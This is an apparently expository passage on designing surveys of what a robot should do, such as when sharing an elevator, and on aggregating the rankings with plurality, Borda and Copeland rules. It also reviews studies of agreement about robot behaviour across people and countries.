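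Online surveys also attract people who click through without reading. An attention check asks about something the scenario plainly states, such as whether the person was inside the elevator. Cruz and colleagues included one and recruited from a pool vetted by a screening company, but they still excluded 14, 18 and 22 of the 100 people in their three surveys for incomplete answers or not following directions. Fairstein and colleagues offered a 75% bonus for passing their recall test, and on average about 58 of every 75 people passed. Lee and colleagues started participants facing away from the robot, so that nobody could complete the task without engaging with the scene, and dropped 13 of 100 participants because their records showed they hadn't finished.

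It is best to set the exclusion rules before looking at the answers. Strict rules can remove the wrong people. If the designer rejects everyone whose written explanation is unclear, the sample will include fewer people who struggle with the language, even though they also use elevators. Reporting the winning actions with and without the excluded respondents would show whether the exclusions change the result.

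Another check is to repeat a scenario later in the survey with the actions in a different order. A respondent who ranks four actions at random has only a 1 in 24 chance of giving the same ranking again. A changed ranking can be a sign of carelessness, but the respondent may also be torn between two actions, which a designer should want to know. In Stanford ILIAD's *Banana Experiment*, participants first decide which shelf a robot should put a banana on, then rank videos of its attempts from best to worst, six at a time, and are asked to stick to their original preference. This is sensible for training a robot on one person's wishes, but in an opinion survey it would hide indecision. The experiment's two-question quiz on the instructions and its undo button are worth copying.

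### Whose answers to collect

The general public is the easiest group to reach, through paid survey sites, and is suitable for a robot that will work in streets and shops. For a robot in one hospital, the patients, visitors and staff who share its corridors are a better choice, and a notice by the elevator may reach them. The robot's owners know what the deliveries are for and will probably be responsible if something goes wrong, but they have an interest in the robot getting the elevator. The designer should record which group each respondent belongs to, because a combined total could hide a disagreement between the people who send packages and the people who have to wait.

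Another option is to survey experts. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* explains why it is hard to choose between them and ordinary adults. Common opinion may be a poor guide, since most drivers speed and that doesn't make speeding right. But it's unclear who counts as an expert in ethics, and those who might qualify disagree deeply. The researchers used philosophy professors who teach ethics as their experts, and they admit that these professors may not know much about robots. They suggest that an action is more likely to be right if both experts and ordinary adults support it.

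For *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) collected 100 valid responses from ordinary adults on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 22 from the 30 ethics experts they invited. In one scenario, a robot taught an older adult to sort pills and could deceive them with false encouragement. In the other, it played Connect Four with a child and could deceive them by losing on purpose or letting them cheat. Ordinary adults answered yes or no, while experts answered according to several ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and could also say they were uncertain.

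Chen and colleagues compared two cases in which the learner was frustrated. In the first, the learner had made one mistake. In the second, the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly or the child had lost five games in a row. In the second case, ordinary adults were significantly less willing to accept deception in the pill sorting than in the game, and so were the experts under every theory except social justice theory. In the first case, the only significant difference was under the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and people's needs.

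That exception looks flimsy. The researchers used McNemar's test, which excludes everyone who gave the same answer for both scenarios and checks whether the rest lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The p-value for the ethics of care was 0.03125, which is what the test gives if six experts answered differently for the two scenarios and all six leaned the same way. For Kantian ethics it was 0.0625, the result for five. A single expert could therefore account for the difference between a significant and an insignificant result.

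The agreement in the second case is more convincing, but the scenarios differ in the task and the person's age as well as the risk. People may have objected to deceiving a patient about medicine, or to deceiving an adult at all. The experts also answered a different question, since they reported what a theory implies, which may not be what they would want a robot to do.

Experts chose the option to be uncertain for 22% of their answers about pills and 38% of those about the game, and Chen and colleagues removed these answers before comparing the scenarios. Some experts may just have been unfamiliar with a theory. Ordinary adults had no such option, so anyone who couldn't decide had to guess or go along with one side, and the survey recorded their answer as a firm opinion. A survey about robot behaviour should offer "I can't decide" and report how many people choose it.

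The survey should also say clearly that a robot is acting. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's early scenarios as interactions between people and leaves open whether the answers carry over to robots. Cruz and colleagues later tested this with text-based surveys. They concluded that people judged humans and robots similarly, but their counts show sizeable gaps. Deceiving a child in the board game was acceptable in 71% of answers when a human did it and 51% when a robot did. Acceptance of deception was also about ten percentage points lower for robots in the pill and swimming scenarios. The surveys used different respondents and ran almost three weeks apart, so the robot may not explain all of the difference, but a designer shouldn't assume that people will accept the same behaviour from a robot as from a person.

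Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that language models' judgments of robot deception matched people's in high-risk scenarios but diverged notably in low-risk ones. Sharing an elevator is usually low-risk, so the designer still needs to survey people, even though asking a language model to play the respondents would save money.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the designer wants to know what share *p* of a large population would rank dialogue first in one situation. For a random sample and a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the number of respondents needed is

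*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The designer doesn't know *p* in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. With *e* = 0.05, this gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, or 385 people. If about a fifth of them will fail the attention checks, the designer should recruit 482. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes about four times as many valid responses, 1,537. By the same formula, the margin in the 2022 survey would be about 10 points for the 100 ordinary adults and about 21 points for the 22 experts, even if both groups had been random samples, which they weren't.

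The margin of error on the lead between two options is larger than the five-point margin on each share. If 45% of 385 respondents rank dialogue first and 35% rank yielding first, the margin on the ten-point lead is about nine points, so the lead is just large enough to call dialogue the winner. If the lead were five points, the designer would need to survey more people or treat the result as undecided.

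If everyone ranks all twelve elevator situations, 385 people give enough rankings for every situation. With 729 situations and twelve per person, it would take 23,389 people to get 385 rankings for each. Several answers from one person shouldn't be counted as if they came from different people, as in the elevator pilot. Cruz and colleagues counted them that way when they tested 246 answers from 82 respondents about a robot playing with an older adult, so their evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

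Estimating the views of subgroups separately requires a much larger survey. If 2% of the population use a wheelchair, a random sample of 385 people will include about eight wheelchair users, and the margin of error for their views will be around 35 percentage points. A random sample would need 19,250 people to include 385 wheelchair users. It is far cheaper to recruit them separately, for example through disability organisations, and then give their answers less weight when calculating a figure for the whole population. Separate estimates for wheelchair users, other visitors and staff would need 385 people in each group, 1,155 in total. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would still be about seven points.

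All of this assumes random selection. An open web survey can collect 10,000 answers and still mostly reach people who like robots, and the formula does not correct for that.

A survey for a robot in one building needs fewer people. If 200 people use the elevator regularly, a random sample of 132 gives the same five-point margin, because it covers most of the population. If 20 of the regular users are in wheelchairs, the formula requires surveying all 20, which a designer could do in an afternoon.

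## Combining rankings into one action

A survey may give the designer several hundred rankings for each situation, but the robot can take only one action. There are dozens of rules for combining rankings into a single choice, and they can give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different winners. The designer therefore needs to know what each rule favours before trusting its result.

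### Four ways to count

Suppose respondents rank *m* actions, and σᵢ(*a*) is the position that respondent *i* gives action *a*. Let *w*(*a*, *b*) be the number of respondents who rank *a* above *b*.

- Plurality picks the action with the most first places, which is the number of respondents with σᵢ(*a*) = 1.
- The Borda count gives each action the score B(*a*) = Σᵢ (*m* − σᵢ(*a*)) and picks the highest. With four actions, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place nothing.
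- A Condorcet winner is an action *a* with *w*(*a*, *b*) > *w*(*b*, *a*) for every other action *b*.
- Copeland's rule gives an action one point for each other action it beats in this way and half a point for each it ties with, then picks the highest total.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, so choosing the Condorcet winner isn't a complete rule. Copeland's rule picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, since no other action can win all its comparisons, and otherwise still returns an action or a tie.

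In the 18th century, the French contemporaries Borda and Condorcet began arguing about which of their methods is better, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the question still isn't settled. Both methods use the same information. A respondent who ranks an action second out of four places it above two others and gives it 2 points, so an action's Borda score is also the total number of votes it gets in its head-to-head comparisons. Condorcet's method considers only which action wins each comparison, while Borda's also counts the margin.

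### Three invented profiles

The following profiles are invented. In each, 20 people rank what a robot with an urgent package should do when someone else wants the elevator. The robot can yield (Y), open a dialogue (D), insist on taking the elevator (I) or do nothing (N).

| Profile | Respondents | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | I > D > Y > N |
| 1 | 7 | Y > D > N > I |
| 1 | 5 | D > Y > N > I |
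| 2 | 11 | Y > D > N > I |
| 2 | 9 | D > N > I > Y |
| 3 | 7 | Y > D > I > N |
| 3 | 7 | D > I > Y > N |
| 3 | 6 | I > Y > D > N |

The rules give these results:

| Profile | Plurality | Borda count | Condorcet winner | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | D | D | D |
| 2 | Y | D | Y | Y |
| 3 | tie between Y and D | D | none | tie between Y, D and I |

In Profile 1, eight of the 20 respondents rank insisting first, seven rank yielding first and five rank dialogue first. Plurality voting therefore makes the robot insist, although the other 12 respondents rank insisting last and it would lose 12 to 8 against any other action, even doing nothing. Insisting wins because those 12 split their first places between yielding and dialogue.

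Dialogue gets 8 × 2 + 7 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 45 Borda points, against 39 for yielding, 24 for insisting and 12 for doing nothing. It also beats every other action head to head, by 12 to 8 against insisting, 13 to 7 against yielding and 20 to 0 against doing nothing. This is a very clear case against plurality, but it doesn't support every rule that counts more than first places. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the action with the fewest first places and moves those votes to each person's next choice, removes doing nothing and then dialogue. Yielding then beats insisting by 12 to 8.

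Profile 2 is harder. Eleven people, a majority, put yielding first, so plurality and Copeland's rule both pick it. But the other nine put it last, and dialogue wins the Borda count by 49 points to 33. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar result counterintuitive. In its example, three of five people name blue as their favourite colour, but Borda picks red, which those three rank second. The Borda result looks more sensible at an elevator. If the people the robot meets resemble the respondents, yielding would give nearly half of them their last choice, while dialogue would give everyone their first or second.

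However, dialogue's lead depends on two actions that nobody ranked first, insisting and doing nothing. If the designer removes both, the same rankings favour yielding over dialogue by 11 to 9, and yielding also wins the Borda count. Dialogue wins with the full list because nine people rank both unpopular actions between dialogue and yielding, so each of them gives dialogue three more points than yielding. Each of the other 11 gives yielding only one more point than dialogue. If the designer removes only one of the two actions, dialogue still wins by 29 points to 22.

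A designer could cause the same effect by accident by listing near-duplicates of an action. These split the action's first places under plurality, but can help it under Borda. If the list contained only yielding and two slightly different ways of opening a dialogue, and everybody ranked the second version just below the first, dialogue would again win by 29 to 22. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options as a weakness of Borda-like methods, along with their tendency to favour a broadly acceptable second choice over what a majority wants.

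Designers may be using Borda without having chosen an aggregation rule. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to learn from people's choices between pairs of options, gives each option a score and assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people will choose the higher-scoring option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that with unlimited data and complete freedom to set the scores, fitting this model puts the options in Borda order, even when people disagree. If the designer first replaces the answers about each pair with the majority's choice, the order follows Copeland's rule instead. The paper is about language models, but the proof doesn't depend on what the options are, so it also applies to people comparing a robot's actions.

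In Profile 3, respondents prefer yielding over dialogue by 13 to 7, dialogue over insisting by 14 to 6, and insisting over yielding by 13 to 7. So whatever the robot does, most respondents would rather it did something else. Each respondent's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the designer combines the rankings.

Dialogue wins under Borda in Profile 3 with 41 points, against 40 for yielding and 39 for insisting. The mathematician Donald Saari has an argument that supports this result. Among six people from each of the three groups, yielding, dialogue and insisting each come first, second and third equally often, so the opinions of those 18 people arguably cancel out. Of the remaining two, one ranks yielding first and dialogue second, and the other ranks dialogue first and yielding third, which gives dialogue its one-point lead. This is a reasonable way to break the deadlock,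 but it makes the robot's behaviour depend on two people out of 20.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to ask whether some cleverer rule avoids all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, in one precise sense, no rule can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

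1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one action to another, the group ranking does too.
4. There is no respondent whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others think.
5. The group's order of two actions depends only on how each respondent orders those two.

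If there are three or more actions, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition, as Profile 3 shows, and Borda fails the fifth. Suppose the nine people in Profile 2 who rank yielding last change their ranking to D > Y > N > I. All 20 people still order yielding and dialogue as before, but yielding now wins with 51 points to dialogue's 49. Arrow's condition is about this kind of change, where some people rerank the same list of actions. Removing actions from the list is a slightly different problem, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the vote doesn't seem to illustrate the condition he meant to explain.

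The problem remains even if the robot needs only one action rather than a complete group ranking. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem covers procedures that pick a single winning action or a set of acceptable ones. They conclude that a designer who wants to avoid giving some people a dictatorship or a veto has to relax the fifth condition and let opinions about other actions affect the choice between two.

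Under the theorem, each rule must fail one of the conditions for some possible set of rankings. The designer may never meet one of those sets, so the theorem doesn't make every survey result arbitrary. For instance, people may care mainly about how assertive the robot is. From least to most assertive, the actions are N, Y, D and I. If each respondent has a favourite action on that scale and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction, majority preferences never form a circle when the number of respondents is odd. The middle respondent's favourite action also beats all the others. Every ranking in Profile 1 fits this pattern, and the middle respondent's favourite is dialogue. In Profile 3, the six people who rank insisting first, yielding second and dialogue third don't fit it.

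Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "bad", instead of rankings. Giving each action its median grade meets versions of all five conditions, but only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ widely, an impossibility much like Arrow's applies.

### Strategic answers

The revised version of Profile 2 also shows how respondents could get their favourite action chosen by lying about their second choice. Suppose the nine honestly think D > Y > N > I, so yielding would win by 51 to 49. If two of them falsely rank yielding last, it loses four points and dialogue wins by 49 to 47.

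If both sides do this, with the 11 who prefer yielding ranking dialogue last and the nine who prefer dialogue ranking yielding last, doing nothing gets 40 points, yielding 33, dialogue 27 and insisting 20. The robot would then stand silently in the hall, although every respondent actually prefers both yielding and dialogue to doing nothing.

Changing the rule doesn't remove the temptation altogether, because any rule that always picks one action, can pick at least three different ones and doesn't simply obey one respondent will sometimes reward a false ranking (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). With plurality in Profile 1, the five people who prefer dialogue could stop the robot from insisting by ranking yielding first. But some rules are harder to manipulate than others. The two liars above would achieve nothing under Copeland's rule, because 11 people would still prefer yielding to dialogue.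 Borda is said to have told critics who raised the problem that his scheme was only intended for honest people. Saari has since shown that, of the rules that give points by position, Borda's is the one a small group can manipulate in the fewest profiles.

Strategic ranking probably isn't much of a worry in a typical online survey. To manipulate the result, a respondent has to care what the robot does, know which rule the designer will use and have a good idea of how others will answer. A paid worker ranking actions for a robot in another city meets none of these conditions. Careless answers are far more common than strategic ones.

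Strategic voting is more realistic in a single building. Suppose there are only 30 respondents, and the staff who send packages know that the survey will decide who gets the elevator. A few of them could agree to rank yielding last. An open web survey that shows running totals has a similar weakness, because people can see which action to vote against and send the link to friends. The designer can make this harder by hiding the totals until the survey closes, allowing one answer per person and comparing the results under Borda and Copeland's rule. If the two results differ because a large group ranked its favourite's main rival last, the group may be voting strategically or may honestly object to that action. The designer can't tell which from the rankings alone, and would need to ask for reasons.

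### Ties and incomplete rankings

Exact ties are fairly common in small surveys. If ten people prefer yielding and ten prefer dialogue, a rule can pick one only by treating some respondents or actions differently from others. This is why Noothigattu and colleagues let their rules return more than one winner. An odd number of respondents prevents exact ties in head-to-head comparisons if everyone ranks every action, but three actions can still tie under Copeland's rule.

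By default, many programs break ties by the order of the actions in the spreadsheet. This is the worst tie-breaker because it always favours the tied action listed first. A second aggregation rule is better. Black's procedure, for example, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. It would choose dialogue in Profile 1, yielding in Profile 2 and dialogue in Profile 3.

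The designer could also let the robot choose at random each time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on controversial questions it may be fairer for a language model not to give the same answer every time. For an elevator robot this seems worse, because people who meet it every morning need to know what it will do. If two actions are still tied after the second rule, a sensible design would pick the one the robot can correct if it turns out to be a mistake. A robot that opens a dialogue can still yield a moment later, but once it has yielded and the doors have closed, it can't ask anything.

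Incomplete rankings cause more trouble than ties. Some people rank only their favourite, so the designer has to decide how many points the other actions get. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) describes two versions of Borda. One gives the unranked actions no points, and the other gives each of them the average of the points that are left. If someone ranks only dialogue, it gets 3 points in either version, and the remaining three actions get either nothing or (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point each. The average is safer because the first version lets people deny points to their second choice by leaving it unranked, without having to lie.

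Neither version can replace the missing opinions. If the eight people in Profile 1 who want the robot to insist don't rank anything else, dialogue loses 16 points and yielding loses 8. If unranked actions get the average score, each gets 8 points back and yielding wins by 39 to 37. If they get no points, yielding wins by 31 to 29. Copeland's rule also switches to yielding, because the people who still rank the two prefer yielding by 7 to 5. This is another reason to require full rankings when the list is short.

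### Ruling out unacceptable actions

If respondents also marked which actions they find unacceptable, the designer can first exclude any action that more than a certain share of respondents, such as one third, marked unacceptable. The designer then applies another rule to choose a winner from the remaining actions.

Suppose that the 12 people in Profile 1 who rank insisting last also find it unacceptable. They are 60% of respondents, so the threshold excludes insisting. Dialogue then wins under plurality, with 13 first places to yielding's seven. Here, the threshold stops plurality from choosing the action that most respondents rank last, without requiring a more complicated rule.

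If the nine people who rank yielding last in Profile 2 find it unacceptable, then 45% of respondents reject it. A threshold of one third excludes yielding and leaves dialogue as the obvious choice, but a threshold of one half keeps it. If those nine merely prefer the other actions, yielding stays in at either threshold. The rankings are identical in both cases, although the cases are very different for the robot. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) describes a rule called antiplurality, which picks the action that the fewest people rank last. It needs no extra question about acceptability, but it doesn't settle the choice in Profile 2, where dialogue and doing nothing tie because nobody ranks either last.

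A low threshold for excluding actions lets a minority veto them. With a threshold of one third, seven of 20 people can exclude any action by marking it unacceptable, even if they don't object to it. With a threshold of one half, a robot could keep doing something that 45% of people find unacceptable. A lower threshold makes sense for actions that could frighten someone or leave them stranded, and a higher one for matters of taste.

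The designer also has to decide whether to recalculate the scores after excluding an action. If most people in Profile 2 find insisting and doing nothing unacceptable, recalculating without those two actions makes yielding the Borda winner, while keeping the original scores leaves dialogue ahead. Recalculating seems more natural, because it is odd for an action the robot will never take to affect its choice between the other two. If every action fails the threshold, the robot shouldn't take the least unpopular one. That result suggests the list is missing an option, and the designer should go back to the survey.

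### How easily the winner changes

A table of winners doesn't show how close the results were. The designer can estimate this by resampling the respondents. From the original 20 people, the designer draws 20 at random, replacing each person after the draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The designer then applies the rule to this new group, records the winner and repeats the process thousands of times. If the survey covers several situations, the designer should include all of a person's rankings each time that person is drawn, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

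For the invented profiles, it is possible to calculate what an unlimited number of redraws would show:

| Profile and rule | Original winner | Wins again | Another action wins | Tie or no winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plurality | I | 48% | 37% | 14% |
| 1, Condorcet | D | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| 1, Borda | D | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| 2, Condorcet | Y | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| 2, Borda | D | 94% | 2% | 4% |
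| 3, Borda | D | 43% | 57% | 0% |

When the group is redrawn, plurality's decision to insist in Profile 1 holds less than half the time. The one-point win in Profile 3 is no more stable, so the designer should treat that situation as undecided. In Profile 2, both rules use the same 20 rankings, but Borda's choice is much more stable than the majority's. Borda's choice would change only if the redrawn group had at least 16 people who prefer yielding, while an 11 to 9 majority changes if two people switch sides.

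A larger survey helps a lot. With 400 respondents divided in the same proportions as Profile 2, yielding would keep its majority in about 97.5% of redraws. But resampling shows only the effect of chance in choosing respondents, and every redraw will leave out any group the survey missed, such as wheelchair users.

Respondents may also be unsure of their own rankings. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) tests a version of this by randomly swapping neighbouring options in people's rankings. The researchers generated 500 altered elections for each amount of swapping and looked for the point at which the original winner won less than half of them. Borda winners usually survived more swaps than plurality winners. The researchers suggest this is because a plurality winner has the most first places to lose, and a rival whom many people rank second needs only a few swaps to overtake it. The gap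 in points between the winner and the runner-up was a poor guide to how many swaps the winner could survive, so a designer still needs the test when the lead looks large. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, found many fragile winners in real data too, including Formula 1 World Championship results.

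### Which rule suits a robot

The best argument for plurality is that people can answer in a few seconds and everyone understands the result. With only two actions, there is no reason to use anything else, since plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule are all the same as a majority vote. With four actions, plurality can choose the one most people rank last, and the robot will keep doing it until somebody reprograms it.

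Borda suits a robot that deals with a long series of strangers, because it picks the action with the best average position in their rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring breadth of acceptability, and mention the standard criticism that this can help bland options beat distinctive ones, though blandness is not much of a fault in a delivery robot. Borda is also consistent across groups. If staff and visitors separately choose dialogue, the combined group will too. Copeland's rule can fail here. Suppose six staff divide evenly into a circle like the one in Profile 3, so that yielding, dialogue and insisting tie. Three visitors prefer dialogue to yielding by two to one, and all rank insisting last. Dialogue wins among the visitors and ties for first among the staff, but yielding wins in the combined group because it beats each of the others by five to four.

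Borda's main weakness is that it treats the distance between positions as meaningful. Someone who ranks yielding last may hate it or may think all four actions are fine. The Borda result can also depend on which unpopular actions are on the list, which is a serious problem when the designer writes the list.

The argument for Copeland's rule is that, when there is a Condorcet winner, no majority prefers another action to the one chosen. Adding an action that loses to that winner can't change the result. This makes the robot's behaviour easier to defend to the people in the building. People can still change the result by exaggerating their dislike of an action. If the seven people in Profile 1 who prefer yielding answered Y > N > I > D, insisting would beat dialogue by 15 to 5, and dialogue would only tie with yielding. The rule also ignores how large the majorities are and often leaves a tie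 when there is no Condorcet winner.

A reasonable way to combine the rules is to exclude unacceptable actions, then pick the Condorcet winner, using Borda only if there isn't one. The acceptability threshold protects people with strong objections more directly than Borda does, because people state those objections instead of having them inferred from a last-place ranking. In Profile 2, the robot would yield if the minority could accept that and open a dialogue if enough of them couldn't. When the rules still disagree, the designer should check whether the two sides pictured different circumstances before assuming they want different things.

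Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under certain statistical models of people's preferences, the common rules all have a winner in common, but raw survey answers may not fit those models. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer can cite a rule's properties as reasons for what the system does. This justification works only if the designer picks the rule, the threshold and the tie-breaker before seeing the answers. With the rankings in Profile 1, a designer who chose afterwards could justify insisting by using plurality, yielding by using instant runoff, or dialogue by using Borda.

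## How far people agree about what a robot should do

When nearly everyone ranks the same action first, plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule all pick it, so the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters. When opinion is split, the designer still has to program one action, and the robot will perform it in front of many people who preferred another. Most of the evidence on agreement is about robots in homes. It suggests that people disagree a lot about which action is best but considerably less about which actions are acceptable.

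### First choices and acceptable actions

Xu and colleagues surveyed their 100 participants in Chinese. The researchers drew the actions for their 210 home situations from a list of 18 behaviours, such as comforting someone, keeping them quiet company or returning to the charging dock. About ten were feasible in a typical situation. Each person judged about 40 situations, which gave 4,000 answers. In 107 of these the person picked no first choice, and in another 63 they marked their first choice as inappropriate, which left 3,830 usable first choices.

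In the average situation, the most common action drew 51.5% of first choices, well above the 22% or so that the most popular action would get on average if 18 people chose at random from ten. The other respondents, about half, preferred different actions, but some of these were similar to the most common one. When Xu and colleagues grouped the 18 behaviours into seven categories, such as social contact and quiet presence, the most common category drew 63.9% of first choices.

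A designer who programmed the winning action for every situation would match 49.1% of the individual first choices, and the top three actions together cover 83.8%. The 49.1% is a little below the 51.5% because it weights every answer equally rather than every situation, and the researchers had assigned more people to situations that looked divisive in a pilot. All these figures are slightly too high, because with only 11 to 28 first choices per situation, some winners were probably ahead by luck, and a new group would match them less often.

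First choices also exaggerate how much people disagree. In one situation, the robot has a low battery and a task in about 25 minutes that requires it to move around. Of 17 respondents, 11 put docking first and only one put quiet companionship first, but 14 considered docking appropriate and 12 considered companionship appropriate. Most respondents would therefore accept a robot that kept its owner company, even though almost all of them ranked something else first.

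A robot with a single policy seems able to avoid most people's objections even when it misses most of their first choices. Xu and colleagues had a language model choose one action per situation and compared its choices with the human answers. The model's choices matched people's first choices only 41.0% of the time, but respondents had marked the chosen action appropriate in 81.5% of cases and inappropriate in 11.7%. An action chosen at random would have been marked appropriate in 48.4% of cases and inappropriate in 37.3%.

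Each participant also saw one situation twice, and only 43 of the 99 people with usable records made the same first choice both times. Xu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that people have no real preferences about these situations. One repeated question per person can't show whether someone's preferences are stable, and it can't separate inattention from a change of mind or an effect of the surrounding questions. Still, some of the disagreement between people may come from the same inconsistency in individual answers.

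The researchers put the same situations to seven language models, each playing 16 different personalities. After adjusting for the number of answers, the average number of different first choices per situation was 4.68 among people and between 2.06 and 3.46 among the models. The personalities weren't a sample of real people, so the gap applies only to these models and prompts. But a designer who used models like these to identify controversial situations would probably underestimate how much people disagree. Adding more models may not help much, because the ten that Han and colleagues tested tended to share default preferences, such as favouring safety over privacy.

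### Agreement about the extremes

People who disagree about the best action may still agree about what a robot should never do. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), the researchers Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems described Annie, an elderly woman who refuses to take her medication when her care robot reminds her. They asked how far the robot may go in violating her privacy or autonomy to protect her health. They wrote that robots might need substantial tuning by each user if the answers varied widely.

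Their published results come from 223 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Respondents first ranked six actions, including recording Annie's refusal and texting her doctor, by how much they violate her privacy. They ranked another six by how much they violate her autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and giving her the medicine by force. They then marked which of the 12 actions were permissible if refusing the medicine would lead to a given condition, for eight conditions ranging from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia.

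Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement in the rankings with Kendall's *W*. Suppose *N* respondents rank *m* actions, *R*ₐ is the sum of the positions they give action *a*, and *R̄* is the average of these sums. Then

*W* = 12 × Σₐ (*R*ₐ − *R̄*)² / (*N*²(*m*³ − *m*))

*W* is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every action ends up with the same total. It was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, which the researchers considered mediocre.

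A high *W* may only mean that people agree on the worst action. For the three invented elevator profiles used above to compare aggregation rules, *W* is 0.33, 0.41 and 0.60. Profile 3 has no Condorcet winner, but its *W* is the highest because all 20 people rank doing nothing last. A designer who wants to know whether people agree on the best action should look at how many rank each action first and at the head-to-head margins.

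The answers about permissibility were more useful. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than three quarters of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules from these:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain the patient.
- If refusing would lead to acute schizophrenia, it should always do something.
- For the three most severe conditions, it should record the refusal and tell the doctor, a person the patient trusts, or both.
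- For less severe conditions, it should never restrict the patient's autonomy.

These rules mostly cover the mildest and harshest actions. Respondents disagreed about the ones in between, such as whether the robot may tell anyone when the condition is mild, or block the doorway when it is severe. The researchers had also hoped for rules that nearly everyone accepts, but with agreement of just over 75%, as many as 55 of the 223 respondents could object to a rule. Few respondents worked in health care, so it is unclear whether nurses would accept the same rules.

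Vanderelst and Willems suspect that some of the disagreement arose because the scenario was vague and people pictured different robots. They expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular setting. This is plausible, but their survey didn't test it.

### Differences between countries

Some disagreement depends on where people live. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about 15 household situations. Respondents rated each action separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one situation, an emergency occurs while the owner is in the bathroom, and the robot can barge in or knock first. In another, someone asks the robot to judge an outfit. The table gives the average ratings for these and a third situation, with a pooled average that weights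 all 736 respondents equally.

| Situation | Action | US | China | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency in the bathroom | enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Emergency in the bathroom | knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 4.60 |
| Judging an outfit | be honest | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.98 |
| Judging an outfit | be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 4.65 |
| Missing details for a grocery order | ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.60 |
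| Missing details for a grocery order | look them up | 3.72 | 4.47 | 4.16 |

American and Chinese respondents prefer different actions in the bathroom and outfit scenarios. Chinese respondents make up 59% of the sample, yet the action Americans prefer has the higher pooled average in both scenarios, because Americans rated the two actions further apart. In the bathroom scenario, Americans rated entering 1.03 points above knocking, while Chinese respondents rated it 0.23 points below. With those ratings, knocking would have the higher pooled average only if more than about 82% of respondents were Chinese.

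Whether this is fair depends on why the gaps differ. If the Americans cared more about the choice, it seems reasonable for the average to reflect that. But if Chinese respondents use the ends of the scale less, how people fill in questionnaires would determine how robots behave in Chinese homes. A designer could check by counting how many people in each country rated entering above knocking, but Li and colleagues don't report those numbers.

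American and Chinese respondents favoured the same action in several situations. Both wanted the robot to ask about the groceries, to give way to a person walking on the wrong side of a hallway, and to tell only the owner if it overhears that a guest may be allergic to the food. The largest reported difference was over doing nothing about the allergy, which was neither group's favourite. It scored 1.66 among Americans and 4.21 among Chinese respondents. A table of favourite actions would leave out this difference, which matters to anyone deciding what the robot should do if it is unsure what it heard.

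Country accounted for only 3.9% of the variation in ratings of entering the bathroom and 1.5% for knocking, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. Age or sex might explain some of the difference between the countries, because the American respondents were about ten years older on average and 51% of them were women, compared with 64% of the Chinese respondents. The Chinese preference for knocking is a little uncertain because it is small, individual ratings varied widely, and Li and colleagues don't report a separate test of it.

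The details of a situation can also reduce the apparent conflict. People were more willing to let the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese respondents wanted it to be tactful about the owner's or a friend's outfit but honest about a stranger's, by 5.61 to 4.47, so a robot that was always tactful would go against their preferences.

### Differences between individuals

A single measure of reliability can hide how much individuals disagree. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) describe MANNERS-DB, for which they collected 15 people's ratings of robot actions, such as vacuuming, carrying food or starting a conversation, in each simulated living-room scene. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for one set of actions and 0.851 for the other, and treat anything above 0.70 as good agreement.

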